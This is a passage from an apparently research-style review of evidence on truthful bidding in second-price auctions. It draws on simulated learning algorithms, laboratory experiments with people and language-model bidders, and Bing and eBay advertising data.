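Bichler, Gupta and Oberlechner (2024), in *Revenue in First- and Second-Price Display Advertising Auctions*, reproduced the low first-price bids and then changed the algorithms' settings. In runs of 500,000 auctions, Q-learners with a discount factor γ of 0.25 instead of 0.99 bid closer to the equilibrium. Q-learners that started with estimates of zero and kept making random bids at a constant rate reached the equilibrium.

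They also tested other pairs of algorithms. Two bidders using EXP3 reached the first-price equilibrium quickly, and a Q-learner facing an EXP3 bidder reached it more slowly. But two bidders using UCB1, an algorithm that adds a bonus to bids it has seldom tried, kept their bids low, much like the original Q-learners. Bichler and colleagues conclude that low bids are the exception, and they expect bidders in real markets to use different algorithms.

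In *Designing Auctions when Algorithms Learn to Bid*, Rawat (2023) varied ten or more features of the auction and the algorithms at once, in hundreds of trials of up to 100,000 auctions. For Q-learners with constant values, the choice between first-price and second-price rules had a negligible effect on revenue. The number of bidders had a much larger effect, about 11% of average revenue. For contextual bandits, which also use information about each auction, second-price auctions brought in more revenue than first-price auctions.

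Under budget pacing, where bidders scale their bids to make a budget last, first-price auctions brought in more revenue. Rawat measures revenue and does not try to explain the algorithms' behavior, so these results do not show how far bids were from true values. Still, the results make it hard to recommend either format without knowing which algorithms the bidders use.

Advertisers may also pursue something other than profit. Bichler and colleagues prove that truthful bidding remains best in a second-price auction for a bidder who wants the highest return on investment, which they define as profit divided by price. For a value of 0.6 and a price of 0.4, the return is 0.5, and it turns negative only when the price exceeds the value. A bidder who instead maximizes value divided by price gains from every win, however expensive. If all bidders have this goal, everyone making the highest bid allowed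 is an equilibrium.

### Simulations with redrawn values

When values change every round, simulated bidders learn to bid truthfully, as the theorem of Feng and colleagues suggests. In their simulations, two bidders drew values from ten equally likely levels and saw only their own payoffs. The bidders used epsilon-greedy, which bids at random some share of the time and otherwise makes the bid with the best average payoff so far. The random share fell from 100% to 5% over five million auctions, run as 50,000 episodes of 100. Once the random bids stopped, the bidders bid truthfully.

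If the share of random bids fell steadily, each bidder made about 2.6 million of them, or 26,000 for every combination of value and bid. The least harmful mistakes lose 0.005 per round. Against a rival who bids at random, that loss is two to four times the typical sampling error after 26,000 tries of each bid, so the bidders had just about enough evidence to recognize even these mistakes.

Feng and colleagues also trained deep Q-learning bidders on 100 levels. These bidders use a neural network instead of a table of estimates. The network takes the bidder's value as input, so what it learns at a value of 0.50 also affects its bids at 0.51. After 400,000 rounds, both bidders had converged to truthful bidding. When the network also received the previous value, bid and result, bids were approximately truthful.

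Bichler and colleagues ran a similar test with three EXP3 bidders, 21 levels and a reserve price of 0.05. Each bidder kept a separate copy of the algorithm for every value. Over ten million auctions, the bidders' average revenue in both formats was close to the equilibrium prediction. The table compares these runs with the exploration that the theorem would require for a 1% failure bound.

| Simulation | Bidders | Levels | Auctions simulated | Exploration the theorem requires |
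|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues, epsilon-greedy | 2 | 10 | 5 million | 7.7 million |
| Feng and colleagues, deep Q-learning | 2 | 100 | 400,000 | 77 billion |
| Bichler and colleagues, EXP3 | 3 | 21 | 10 million | more than 100 billion |

Feng and colleagues describe their bidders as learning much faster than the theory predicts. With ten bid levels, their simulation is only slightly shorter than the theorem's exploration phase, although the bidders may have become truthful well before the simulation ended. The theorem would not apply to these bidders however long the simulation ran, because they always make 5% of their bids at random. Each false bid therefore has a probability of 0.5%, eight times the maximum the theorem allows.

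With 100 levels the gap is very large, but the two figures do not measure quite the same thing. The theorem is about bidding exactly the true value. In 400,000 rounds, a bidder has any given value about 4,000 times, and bidding one level too low changes the result in only about 40 of them. So the simulation is better evidence that bids come close to true values than that they match them exactly.

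Learning is even easier when the rival does not learn. In *Learning Best Response Policies in Dynamic Auctions via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023), a single learner in a second-price auction converged to truthful bidding against a rival who always bid truthfully.

### Genetic algorithms

In the 1990s, economists simulated learning bidders with genetic algorithms. These algorithms keep a population of bidding rules, copy the more profitable ones, and combine and randomly alter them to produce the next generation. In *Auctions with Artificial Adaptive Agents*, Andreoni and Miller used this kind of adaptive learning to explain why people in laboratory auctions make systematic errors that equilibrium models cannot account for. Their simulated bidders reproduced the patterns in people's bids.

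The auctions in an earlier working paper, *Auctions with Adaptive Artificially Intelligent Agents*, include first-price and second-price auctions, both with independent values and with values that tend to be high or low together. The paper reports many striking parallels between the artificial bidders and people.

Errors in the second-price auction probably occur partly because selection depends on profit, and small mistakes hardly reduce it. Over a short series of auctions, luck can easily outweigh the lost profit, so a rule that bids slightly too high may survive for many generations.

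Duffy and Ünver (2007), in *Internet Auctions with Artificial Adaptive Agents*, later applied the method to the timing of bids. They wanted to explain why last-minute bids are common in online second-price auctions with a fixed end time but not in those without one. Late bidding can also emerge among their simulated bidders.

### Slow convergence or none at all

Simulations are the best evidence on how quickly learners' bids change and what path they typically take, but bids that look settled in a simulation may still change later. Kolumbus and Nisan's low second-price bids and Banchio and Skrzypacz's low first-price bids both look settled in the simulations. The theorems show that the second-price bids are permanent, but that the first-price bids would eventually move to the equilibrium if the bidders kept making random bids.

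Longer runs do not necessarily reveal the difference. Banchio and Skrzypacz also ran 100 million auctions with a constant 0.1% chance of a random bid. Each bidder made about 100,000 random bids, and the first-price bids stayed low. Xu and Zhao's bidders needed more than 10,000 exploratory bids even when every one was a best reply and a lower discount factor sped up convergence.

Results also do not carry over reliably to settings that nobody has simulated. The same first-price auction between two Q-learners can end with bids near 0.24 or near 0.95, depending partly on their starting estimates.

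## Laboratory auctions with people and with language models

Simulated bidders start with no knowledge of auctions and adjust only to their payoffs, while people read the rules first and may work out the best bid before the first auction. A laboratory experiment can test whether they do by giving each subject an induced value, a known amount that the experimenter pays the subject for winning. If that amount is $40, a subject who wins at a price of $25 takes home $15. The subject's true value is then $40, and the experimenter can compare the bid with it. If the experimenter auctioned a coffee mug instead, they wouldn't know how much each subject valued it.

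The economist Vernon Smith set out this method in 1976. Experimenters usually draw new values for every auction, and Feng and colleagues proved that learning algorithms come to bid their true values under the same condition.

### How people bid

In 1987, Kagel, Harstad and Levin compared second-price auctions with English auctions, in which the price rises until only one bidder remains. Their subjects had affiliated values, so when one bidder's value was high, the others' tended to be high too. Georganas, Levin and McGee summarize this and later experiments in *Optimistic Irrationality and Overbidding in Private Value Auctions* (2017). In English auctions, subjects dropped out at their true values almost from the start. In second-price auctions, they bid above their true values on average, even though bidding the true value is the best strategy there too.

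Kagel and Levin repeated the test in 1993 with independent values and groups of five or ten bidders. Li's 2017 experiment returned to affiliated values, and further tests came from Breitmoser and Schweighofer-Kodritsch in 2022 and from Gonczarowski, Heffetz and Thomas in 2023. Shah, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders*, collected the published shares of second-price bids above, at and below the subject's value:

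| Experiment | Above value | At value | Below value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kagel and Levin, five bidders | 67% | 27% | 6% |
| Gonczarowski and co-authors | 41% | 37% | 22% |
| Breitmoser and Schweighofer-Kodritsch | 40% | 44% | 16% |
| Li | 40% | 50% | 10% |

Most overbids are modest. Li's subjects bid about 8% above their values on average. Shah and colleagues estimate that the typical error in Kagel and Levin's five-bidder auctions was about 6% of the average value, compared with 25% in first-price auctions, where bidders have no dominant bid. Both estimates are approximate because Shah and colleagues did not have the original bids and fitted a model to the published summary statistics.

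People therefore make the opposite error from the runner-up in Kolumbus and Nisan's auctions. The runner-up bids too low, which reduces the seller's revenue, while people bid too high, which raises the prices they pay.

### Does practice help?

Repeating the auction does little to reduce overbidding. Harstad (2001), in *Dominant Strategy Adoption and Bidders' Experience with Pricing Rules*, reports that overbidding in second-price auctions is substantial and persists even among subjects who have bid in the format before.

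In Georganas and colleagues' experiment, each subject played 60 paid auctions against randomly chosen rivals, with values between 0 and 100. Bids tended to start low and rise quickly during the first few rounds, with no significant trend after the third.

In *Learning to Bid*, Güth, Ivanova and colleagues (1999) asked subjects for a complete bid function, a rule giving a bid for every value they might draw. The subjects played first-price and second-price auctions repeatedly, along with related games of fair division, and learning did not move their bids toward the theoretical benchmark. When subjects revised a rule, they changed it across the whole range of values, not only near the value they had just drawn. Most learners in the theorems instead keep separate totals for each value. Revising the whole rule spreads lessons across values faster, including mistaken ones.

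Feedback can even do harm. Corrigan and co-authors reported in 2012 that announcing the price between rounds moved bids further from subjects' induced values.

Losing money seems to be the experience that teaches subjects not to overbid. Harstad found less overbidding among subjects who had already lost money by overbidding, and *Understanding overbidding in second price auctions* (Cooper and Fang, 2008) found the same. But in sessions run by Georganas and colleagues, only 31 of the 66 subjects lost money in any of the first 19 auctions, which followed the ordinary rules.

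Laboratory subjects also have far fewer auctions to learn from than learning algorithms do. Feng and colleagues' simulated bidders needed up to five million auctions to become truthful, whereas these subjects had 60. People can't be expected to find the dominant bid in that time by comparing payoffs. They have to reason it out, or at least notice something about the rules that points toward it.

### How costly is overbidding?

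The theorems suggest that the lack of progress may be due to overbidding seldom losing money. Suppose a subject with a value of 50 bids 55 against two truthful rivals whose values are uniform between 0 and 100. The extra 5 changes the result only if the higher rival bid falls between 50 and 55, which happens in about one auction out of 19. Overbidding costs the subject an average of 0.13 per auction, compared with the roughly 4.2 that truthful bidding would earn. At Georganas and colleagues' exchange rates, this average cost is less than one cent.

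They tested this explanation by changing the size of the punishment. In some rounds they multiplied any loss by 0.1 and in others by 20, and they told subjects which multiplier applied. The multiplier doesn't affect the best bid, because a truthful bidder never makes a loss. Four of their nine sessions used the order in this table:

| Losses multiplied by | Rounds | Average overbid, three bidders | Average overbid, six bidders | Auctions ending in a loss |
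|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1–19 | 2.8 | 4.1 | 4–5% |
| 0.1 | 20–39 | 7.5 | 7.5 | 7–9% |
| 20 | 40–60 | 1.1 | 0.4 | under 1% |

Subjects clearly responded to the cost of overbidding, but they did not learn it from their own losses. Bids fell as soon as the multiplier rose to 20, before anyone could have suffered a multiplied loss. Subjects seem to have anticipated the larger losses once they were big enough to think about. An algorithm that adjusts only to payoffs it has received would have kept overbidding for a while.

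Early experience of costly losses did not eliminate overbidding either. In three other sessions, average overbidding rose from 1.1 to 2.4 when the multiplier fell from 20 to 1, compared with 2.8 and 4.0 in the two sets of three-bidder sessions that began with ordinary losses. Some of that difference may reflect which subjects remained, since ten subjects in those sessions went bankrupt, nearly all within ten rounds, and had to stop bidding.

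Small costs can't fully explain the errors, because they don't explain their direction. For the subject with a value of 50, bidding 45 costs about 0.12 per auction, slightly less than bidding 55 does. A subject who avoided only expensive mistakes would underbid at least as often as overbid.

Learning from payoffs would tilt the errors further toward underbidding. Georganas and colleagues told winners the price and their profit, but told losers neither the price nor the other bids. This feedback makes overbidding easier to detect than underbidding, so trial and error should have removed overbids first. Since overbids are far more common, something must be pushing bids up.

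### Misunderstanding, joy of winning and spite

Kagel, Harstad and Levin suspected that people overbid under the illusion that bidding more is free, because a higher bid improves the chance of winning and the winner pays only the second-highest bid. Georganas and colleagues built this idea into a model of "optimistically irrational" bidders, who overestimate how much a higher bid improves their chances and underestimate what they will pay if they win with a bid above their value. With three bidders and fairly small misjudgments, including a price estimate that is 5% too low, the model predicts bids about 5% above value under ordinary rules. The predicted overbid rises to about 10% when losses count a tenth as much and falls to 0.5% when they count twenty times as much.

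Subjects might also overbid because they enjoy winning. Suppose winning is worth an extra amount U to a subject, on top of the money. The best bid then exceeds the value by U divided by the loss multiplier, because a subject will accept a loss as long as the pleasure outweighs it. This also predicts less overbidding when losses count for more, but the predicted changes are much larger than those in the experiment. The U that best fits the bids, about 0.77, gives overbids of 7.7 when losses count a tenth, which is almost exactly right, but only 0.8 under ordinary rules, where subjects overbid by 2.8 to 4.1.

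Georganas and colleagues concede that joy of winning, combined with random errors, fits their second-price data slightly better than their own model does. But they object that joy of winning should also make people overbid in English auctions, where people hardly overbid. This objection is strong because the English auction offers the same prize and the same pleasure of beating others.

Spite may also explain overbidding, since a losing bidder can raise the price the winner pays. Cooper and Fang gave some subjects the chance to buy a noisy signal of their rival's value. Small and medium overbids were more common when subjects thought the rival's value was similar to their own, which fits a version of joy of winning. Large overbids were more common when subjects thought the rival's value was much higher, which fits spite, because a high bid was then unlikely to win and could make the rival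 pay more. Subjects who bought the signal were also significantly more likely to overbid, although a bidder who knows the dominant strategy has no use for information about a rival.

Georganas and colleagues see little sign of spite in their data. Subjects whose values were in the bottom quarter of the range would have the most reason to bid spitefully, but they made only 12 of the 867 bids between 95 and 100.

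Misunderstanding accounts for more of the evidence than the other explanations. It is consistent with bidders' interest in useless information and with the difference between auction formats. *Cross-game Learning and Cognitive Ability in Auctions* (Giebe, Ivanova-Stenzel and colleagues, 2022) also notes that overbidding in second-price auctions is associated with cognitive ability, which would be unexpected if people overbid mainly because they like to win. Joy of winning and spite may still contribute to some bidders' overbidding.

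### Ascending clocks

In an ascending clock auction, a displayed price rises step by step and each bidder decides whether to stay in or leave. The last remaining bidder wins and pays the price at which the final rival left. This is the same rule as in a sealed second-price auction, with each bidder's exit price treated as a bid.

People bid truthfully much more often in this version. In Li's experiment, the share of truthful decisions rose from about 50% with sealed bids to 67% with a clock, and the share above value fell from 40% to 18%. Breitmoser and Schweighofer-Kodritsch found that the truthful share rose from 44% to 83%.

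Li's explanation, which he calls obvious strategy-proofness, is about what a bidder has to compare. Suppose a bidder's value is 40 and the clock shows 30. Leaving now earns zero, while staying until 40 earns zero at worst and a profit at best, so the bidder can see that staying is safe without thinking about what rivals will do. Once the clock passes 40, staying can't earn a profit and may lead to a loss.

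The comparison is harder with sealed bids. To see that a bid of 50 is no better than a truthful bid of 40, the bidder has to compare the two separately for each possible rival bid, as in the table at the start of this report. A bidder who compares only the worst result of bidding 40, which is zero, with the best result of bidding 50, which is a win at a price near zero and a profit near 40, may find the higher bid tempting.

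Some clock auctions show bidders when rivals leave, and others hide it. Subjects do better in both than with sealed bids, so the benefit of a clock does not depend entirely on watching rivals leave. Shah and colleagues estimate that the average error falls from 9.3% of the average value with sealed bids to 5.8% when departures are hidden and 3.5% when they are shown, although the 5.8% figure is much less certain.

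It is less clear that people learn anything general from a clock auction. Harstad found that subjects who had first bid in an English auction later bid closer to their values in sealed second-price auctions, and he used two further treatments to find out why. The subjects had partly learned to consider prices one at a time, but mostly they had gained a crude awareness that overbidding leads to losses. Harstad considers it overly optimistic to say that they learned to recognize the dominant strategy.

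Wording has mixed effects on truthful bidding. Breitmoser and Schweighofer-Kodritsch found that subjects bid truthfully more often when the experimenters described a sealed-bid auction as a clock auction. Gonczarowski and co-authors tried a "menu" description, in which the rivals' bids set a price at which the bidder may buy. This makes the reason for truthful bidding almost explicit, but it had no reliable effect. With the menu description, 34% of bids were truthful, compared with 37% with the usual one.

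### Bidders far from the price

Koo, List and colleagues (2001), in *A random nth-price auction*, point out that second-price auctions reveal bidders' values reasonably well in aggregate but poorly for individuals whose values are far from the market price. These bidders have little reason to bid carefully because they will almost certainly lose.

Their alternative randomly chooses which bid sets the price. With ten bidders, the experimenter draws a number n from 2 to 10, and the n − 1 highest bidders each buy one unit at the nth-highest bid. If n is 4, for example, the three highest bidders each pay the fourth-highest bid. For each bidder, the price to beat is equally likely to be any of the nine rival bids, so a bidder with a low value has a real chance of buying.

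The effect on incentives is easy to calculate if the nine rivals bid truthfully and have values spread uniformly between 0 and 1:

| Bidder's mistake | Average cost, second-price | Average cost, random nth-price |
|---|---|---|
| Value 0.2, bids 0.1 | 0.00000001 | 0.005 |
| Value 0.9, bids 1.0 | 0.035 | 0.005 |

A high-value bidder who makes a mistake loses seven times as much in the second-price auction as in the random nth-price auction, but a low-value bidder loses almost nothing in the second-price auction. Koo and colleagues found the same pattern in behavior. The second-price auction worked better for bidders near the market price, and the random nth-price auction worked better for those far from it.

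*Negative Values in Vickrey Auctions*, by Parkhurst, Shogren and Dickinson, tested second-price and random nth-price auctions with induced values that could be positive or negative, as with a product that some people would pay to avoid. Second-price bids were precise but biased. Bidders with the highest positive values tended to overstate them, and those with the most negative values understated their losses. Random nth-price bids matched the induced values on average but were imprecise, perhaps partly because bidders near the top faced weaker penalties for misbidding.

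The random nth-price auction resembles the randomized auctions of Aggarwal and colleagues but is not strictly incentive-compatible. A false bid reduces the bidder's expected profit only if at least one rival bid can fall between it and the true value. With nine varied rivals, that usually happens within a few auctions. But if every rival bids above 0.3, a bidder with a value of 0.2 can bid anything below 0.3 without losing profit. In the staircase auction, the seller's secret price can fall between any false bid and the true value, whatever the rivals bid.

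Economists have long used the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak method, which draws a price at random in this way, to find out what people will pay. Every false bid lowers the bidder's payoff on average, but often only slightly. Noussair, Robin and Ruffieux compared the method with the second-price auction in 2004 and found that overbidding costs more in the auction when there are three or more bidders.

The theory of randomized auctions is about learners that can add up tiny differences over millions of rounds, so any cost of misbidding above zero is eventually enough to correct their bids. A person in a laboratory has a few dozen rounds, so the size of the cost matters more than whether it is strictly positive. A cost of 0.005 per auction adds up to only 0.1 over 20 auctions for items worth at most 1 each. If the random nth-price auction improves the bids of low-value subjects, it is probably because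 they realize they might actually buy.

### Language models as bidders

Like human subjects and unlike learning algorithms, language models receive the rules before they bid. Their training data also includes a good deal of text about auctions. Shah and colleagues gave five models the same kind of task as the human subjects. In each auction, three copies of one model received separate values between 0 and 49 and instructions to maximize expected profit. The copies had no record of earlier auctions.

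The results below are for second-price auctions with independent values. A bid counts as truthful if it is within 2% of the value, and the average error is expressed as a percentage of the average value. The human figures come from Kagel and Levin's experiment with five bidders.

| Bidder | Truthful bids | Share of other bids that were too high | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 27% | 92% | 5.6% |
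| GPT-4o | 31% | 19% | 8.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 27% | 67% | 9.7% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 74% | 0% | 3.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 4% | 6% | 54.9% |
| GPT-5-mini | 99% | one bid, too low | 0.2% |

Most models that deviate from their true values bid too low, whereas people tend to bid too high. Only Claude 3.5 Haiku tends to overbid, and that result may not be robust, because Zhu, Shah and Parkes (2026), in *Engineering Simplicity*, found that its bids averaged 0.5 below its values in another set of auctions.

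GPT-5-mini, the only one of the five models that reasons at length before answering, bids its value almost every time. It dates from August 2025, and the other four are older. Zhu and colleagues chose weaker models because they wanted bidders that still made mistakes. They also tested a group of more capable models, which bid close to their true values. The underbidding is therefore specific to older or smaller models and is a poor guide to how current ones would bid.

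Clocks help models as well as people. Zhu and colleagues compared sealed bids with a clock that did not reveal when rivals left:

| Model | Average bid minus value, sealed | Average exit price minus value, clock |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | −0.5 | −0.1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −1.6 | −1.2 |
| GPT-4o | −3.3 | −0.5 |
| Gemma 3 27B | −5.3 | −0.3 |

The spread of errors also narrowed, which matters because errors in opposite directions can cancel out in an average. With sealed bids, some models missed their value by 10 to 20, and the clock largely eliminated such errors. In Shah and colleagues' experiments, GPT-5-mini recorded no clock bids because it stated the best strategy at the start instead of going through the sequence of stay-or-leave decisions.

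Describing a sealed-bid auction as a clock auction had less consistent effects. Shah and colleagues told models to treat the bid as an automatic exit price, without changing the rules. GPT-4o's average error fell from 11.8% to 6.2%, and Gemma 3 27B's fell from 26.3% to 13.5%. Claude 3.5 Haiku's error fell only from 8.1% to 7.1%, but its share of truthful bids dropped from 28% to 7% because it replaced a mixture of overbids and accurate bids with slight underbids. Gemini 2.0 Flash's error rose from 5.0% to 9.3%.

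Shah and colleagues explain the Gemini result by saying that the model was already close to truthful and had little room to improve. That would explain an unchanged error, but Gemini's error nearly doubled. Of the four models, only GPT-4o and Gemma clearly benefited from the new wording.

### Better bids without better explanations

Zhu and colleagues also varied the explanation given with a sealed-bid auction. One version, the "payoff tree", set out the possible results of a bid case by case, the comparison that Li's theory identifies as difficult. It roughly halved the models' deviations from truthful bidding. Explaining that a bid determines whether bidders win, but not what they pay, also helped.

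Telling the models to think harder was less useful. Their decisions got worse overall when the prompt asked them to form beliefs about what their opponents would do, which doesn't affect the best bid in a second-price auction. A prompt to consider the worst case for each bid changed the plans the models wrote but had no detectable effect on their bids.

The models wrote a short plan before each bid, and Zhu and colleagues scored these plans for strategic understanding. The texts that improved bids did not produce a matching improvement in the scores. In clock auctions, models dropped out close to their values whether or not they had stated the rule of staying in while the price is below value. The models may still have understood the rule, since a short plan may omit much of what determines a bid. But the results suggest that good bids in one format are weak evidence that a bidder understands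 the principle, much as Harstad found for people who had practiced in English auctions.

In common-value auctions, the item is worth the same to everyone and each bidder sees only a noisy estimate of that worth, so "bid your value" is no longer an adequate rule. Even GPT-5-mini made substantial errors there, averaging about 15% under second-price rules and 30% under first-price rules. Shah and colleagues measure errors differently in these auctions, so the figures are not directly comparable with 0.2%. But a model that had worked out how to bid from first principles should have done better, which also suggests that much of GPT-5-mini's accuracy with private values may come from a standard textbook rule.

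### Repeated auctions with a language model

A single auction tests whether a bidder understands the rules, but it can't show whether a bidder who starts out bidding wrongly would learn from the results, which is what the convergence theorems are about. Zhu and colleagues used only one-shot auctions, and nearly all of Shah and colleagues' laboratory-style auctions were one-shot too.

Shah and colleagues did test learning once, by having GPT-4o play 15 auctions in a row with new values each time. Before each bid, they gave the model a record of its past values and profits, the prices, and every bidder's past bids, and told it to learn from this history. Its average error in second-price auctions was 12.8% in the first five rounds and 14.5% in the last five, a difference that could easily be chance. Its error in first-price auctions stayed at 25%.

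This kind of learning differs from that of the algorithms in the theorems because the model itself did not change between rounds. Only the text it was given changed, so any improvement had to come from drawing conclusions from the record. Careful reading of the record was enough, because in a second-price auction a bidder can work out from the full list of bids what any other bid would have earned.

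But the record contained very little evidence. GPT-4o's typical error was to bid about 3 below its value. Against two truthful rivals with values between 0 and 49, an underbid of that size changes the result in about 6% of auctions, so the model would have missed about one purchase in 15 auctions because of it.

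## Bids in online marketplaces

Unlike laboratory experimenters, online marketplaces don't have data on bidders' true values. When an advertiser bids $0.60 for a click, the platform records the bid, the price and whether anyone clicked, but the click might be worth $0.60 to the advertiser or $1. Researchers therefore have to infer values from bids by making an assumption about how advertisers behave, and they can't assume truthful bidding if that is what they want to test.

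### Why search advertisers should bid below their values

Much of the evidence comes from Bing, Microsoft's search engine, which sells several ad positions at once under the generalized second-price rule. Bing multiplies each bid by a score for the advertiser and ranks advertisers by the result. For each click, an advertiser pays the lowest bid that would have kept its position.

With one position and equal scores, this is a second-price auction. With several positions, a bidder can gain by bidding low enough to drop to a cheaper one. Nisan and Noti (2016), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Regret-Based Econometrics*, used five positions that get 38, 29, 20, 11 and 2 clicks per 100 auctions, and five bidders who value a click at 45, 39, 33, 27 and 21 coins. If the other four bid truthfully, the bidder with a value of 45 has these choices:

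| Bid | Clicks per 100 auctions | Price per click, generalized second-price | Profit, generalized second-price | Profit, Vickrey-Clarke-Groves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 39 | 38 | 39 | 228 | 630 |
| 33 to 39 | 29 | 33 | 348 | 576 |
| 27 to 33 | 20 | 27 | 360 | 468 |
| 21 to 27 | 11 | 21 | 264 | 306 |
| Below 21 | 2 | 0 | 90 | 90 |

Truthful bidding is best under Vickrey-Clarke-Groves pricing, but under the generalized second-price rule, a bid of 30 earns 58% more than a truthful bid. An advertiser on Bing that bids well below its value may therefore have learned a very good strategy.

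### Inferring values from low regret

Economists used to infer values by assuming that bids were in equilibrium. Nekipelov, Syrgkanis and Tardos (2015), in *Econometrics for Learning Agents*, assume only that an advertiser has low regret and that its value per click stays the same over the period they study. Their method has three steps:

1. For every fixed bid b′ that the advertiser could have made throughout, rerun the recorded auctions with that bid. Work out how much the advertiser's average clicks and average cost would have changed, ΔP(b′) and ΔC(b′).
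2. If the advertiser's value is v and its average regret is at most ε, no fixed bid could have earned more than ε extra. So v·ΔP(b′) ≤ ΔC(b′) + ε for every b′.
3. Keep every pair of v and ε that satisfies all of these inequalities.

Suppose an advertiser gets 10 clicks per 100 searches at a total cost of 4. A higher bid would have brought 15 clicks at a cost of 9, so the five extra clicks would have cost 1 each. If the advertiser has no regret, a click is worth at most 1. A lower bid would have brought 6 clicks at a cost of 1.8, saving 0.55 for each click lost, so a click is worth at least 0.55. If the advertiser's regret could be as high as 0.5 per 100 searches, the range widens to between 0.425 and 1.1.

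Sometimes no value is consistent with zero regret. If the five extra clicks had cost only 0.5 each, a click would have to be worth at most 0.5 and at least 0.55. The smallest regret that removes the contradiction is about 0.11 per 100 searches, at a value of about 0.52. To get a single estimate for each ad, Nekipelov and colleagues choose the value that minimizes regret as a share of what the best fixed bid would have earned.

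The method is weakest where theory predicts the largest errors. In Kolumbus and Nisan's second-price auction, the runner-up has a value of 0.5 and the high bidder eventually always bids at least 0.51. In those later rounds, any value from 0 to 0.51 fits the runner-up's bids with no regret, so an analyst who saw only those rounds couldn't tell whether an average bid of 0.27 was far too low or far too high. To infer the runner-up's value, the analyst would need to see the same rival bids that the runner-up would need to learn to bid truthfully.

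### Bids and regret on Bing

Search auctions provide more variation for the method to use, because rivals, scores and click rates differ from search to search. Nekipelov and colleagues studied one week of data from nine Bing accounts in a single industry. Bids in these accounts changed up to several times an hour, which suggests that software set them. Each account contained many listings, which are ads with their own bids.

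In a typical account, the average bid was about 60% of the estimated value. Bids on almost 30% of listings were consistent with practically no regret. Regret in the rest was spread roughly evenly between zero and 40% of what the best fixed bid would have earned. Nekipelov and colleagues interpret this as a mixture of listings whose bids have settled and listings whose bidders are still learning. One week of data can't confirm that, since a listing would also show regret if its value had changed during the week. The researchers suggest that such a change may explain why bids on a few listings appear to exceed their values.

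Kolumbus and Nisan's runner-up also bids a little over half its value, but this similarity is weak evidence of a shared cause. The runner-up bids low because nothing corrects its bid, whereas a Bing advertiser may bid low because the payment rule rewards low bids. The 60% figure also depends on estimated values, which nobody could check against real ones.

### Checking the method against known values

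Nisan and Noti could check this using data from an experiment by Noti, Nisan and Yaniv (2014). The experiment put 120 people in groups of five, and each group played 1,500 ad auctions in 25 minutes. Each person's value stayed the same throughout. Half the groups used the generalized second-price rule and half used Vickrey-Clarke-Groves pricing.

Bids never settled, even when truthful bidding was the dominant strategy and participants knew their values, and people changed their bids more often over time. Regret, the earnings lost by not using the best fixed bid, fell unevenly. In the second half, participants with the highest value lost less than 6% of what that bid would have earned, while those with the lowest value lost more than 50%. Low-value participants bid too much, apparently because they kept trying to win the better positions. The runner-up made the opposite error, bidding too little,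 in auctions where values were also fixed.

Under Vickrey-Clarke-Groves pricing, a participant's average bid in the second half differed from their value by 17% on average. The low-regret method estimated values no more accurately than the average bid did. Both had a typical error of about 23%, on a measure that gives large errors more weight. Under the generalized second-price rule, the low-regret method's error was about 26%, compared with 29% and 31% for two methods that assume equilibrium.

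In *A "Quantal Regret" Method for Structural Econometrics in Repeated Games* (2017), Nisan and Noti improved the estimates by averaging all possible values, with exponentially less weight on values that imply more regret. Under the generalized second-price rule, which Bing uses, this cut the typical error from 8.0 coins to 5.1. Always guessing the middle value of 33 would have given an error of 8.5, so the original method recovered little about individual participants' values under this rule, at least when the bidders were people with 25 minutes of practice. Bidding software may have lower regret, which would make its values easier to infer.

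### Do low-regret models predict bids?

Researchers can also test a model of learning without knowing bidders' true values, by checking whether it predicts later bids. In *Bid Prediction in Repeated Auctions with Learning*, Noti and Syrgkanis (2020) did this with two weeks of Bing data on 13 popular keywords and thousands of bidders. They estimated each advertiser's value and learning rate from earlier hours and then forecast its later bids.

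One test covered stable conditions, and the other covered days when an advertiser bid significantly more in the daytime than at night. In the second test, the models learned from the night bids and predicted the day bids. The table gives the average error as a percentage of the actual bid.

| Model | Stable conditions | Night to day |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest, using the last two bids | 10.4% | 20.3% |
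| Online gradient ascent, a low-regret learner | 12.0% | 16.5% |
| Best reply to the previous hour | 27.4% | 19.7% |

The low-regret learning model described the advertisers better than a model that assumes they always respond optimally to the latest competition. Some of its advantage over the random forest came from extra information, because the economic models used hourly data on what alternative bids would have earned. When Noti and Syrgkanis gave a neural network similar data, its error in the night-to-day test was only slightly higher than the low-regret model's.

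They also tried a model in which advertisers care about their ads' visibility as well as profit from clicks. This cut the median error under stable conditions from 9.3% to 7.8%. If advertisers pay partly to be seen, a single value per click doesn't describe what they want, and estimates such as the 60% figure are less reliable. But the printed formula rewards distance from a target level of visibility, so either a minus sign is missing or the model fits something other than a preference for the target. The better predictions show that the simple model leaves something out, though it's unclear what.

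Not all bidders have low regret. *Learning and Trust in Auction Markets* (2017) applies the method of Nekipelov and colleagues to ad auctions on the property website Zillow. Many bidders there had high regret relative to their values, even at the value that minimized their regret. The method assumes low regret, so its value estimates for those bidders have little support.

### Bids that cycle

In a 2026 survey, Hartline writes that there is plenty of evidence that persistent bidders in frequent auctions, such as those for online ads, are not in equilibrium. Their bids move in cycles and appear to be set by algorithms. *Strategic Bidder Behavior in Sponsored Search Auctions* documents such cycles in auctions run by Overture, an early seller of search ads.

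Players can go through such cycles and still have low regret. In Hartline's example, two players in a version of rock-paper-scissors keep replying to each other's last move, repeating the same six pairs of moves forever, yet neither has any regret in the long run.

A bidder whose value is constant but whose bids keep changing isn't always bidding truthfully. But Overture's winners paid their own bids, and Kolumbus and Nisan's simulations of first-price auctions with two ad positions produced similar cycles. These cycles are weak evidence of whether learners become truthful in a second-price auction, where the best bid doesn't depend on rivals' bids.

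### Experienced eBay traders

Another approach is to recruit marketplace users for an experiment that assigns them known values. In *Behavior in second-price auctions by highly experienced eBay buyers and sellers*, Garratt, Walker and Wooders (2011) ran sealed-bid second-price auctions over the internet with people who had traded extensively on eBay.

Most of these traders still did not bid their values. They were no more likely to overbid than to underbid, whereas inexperienced laboratory subjects mostly overbid. The seller's revenue was not significantly different from what truthful bidding would have produced, but the auctions were much less efficient than earlier laboratory auctions, capturing less of the possible gain from trade. Overbids raise some prices and underbids lower others, so their effects on revenue can roughly cancel, but either error can reduce efficiency by giving the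 item to someone who values it less.

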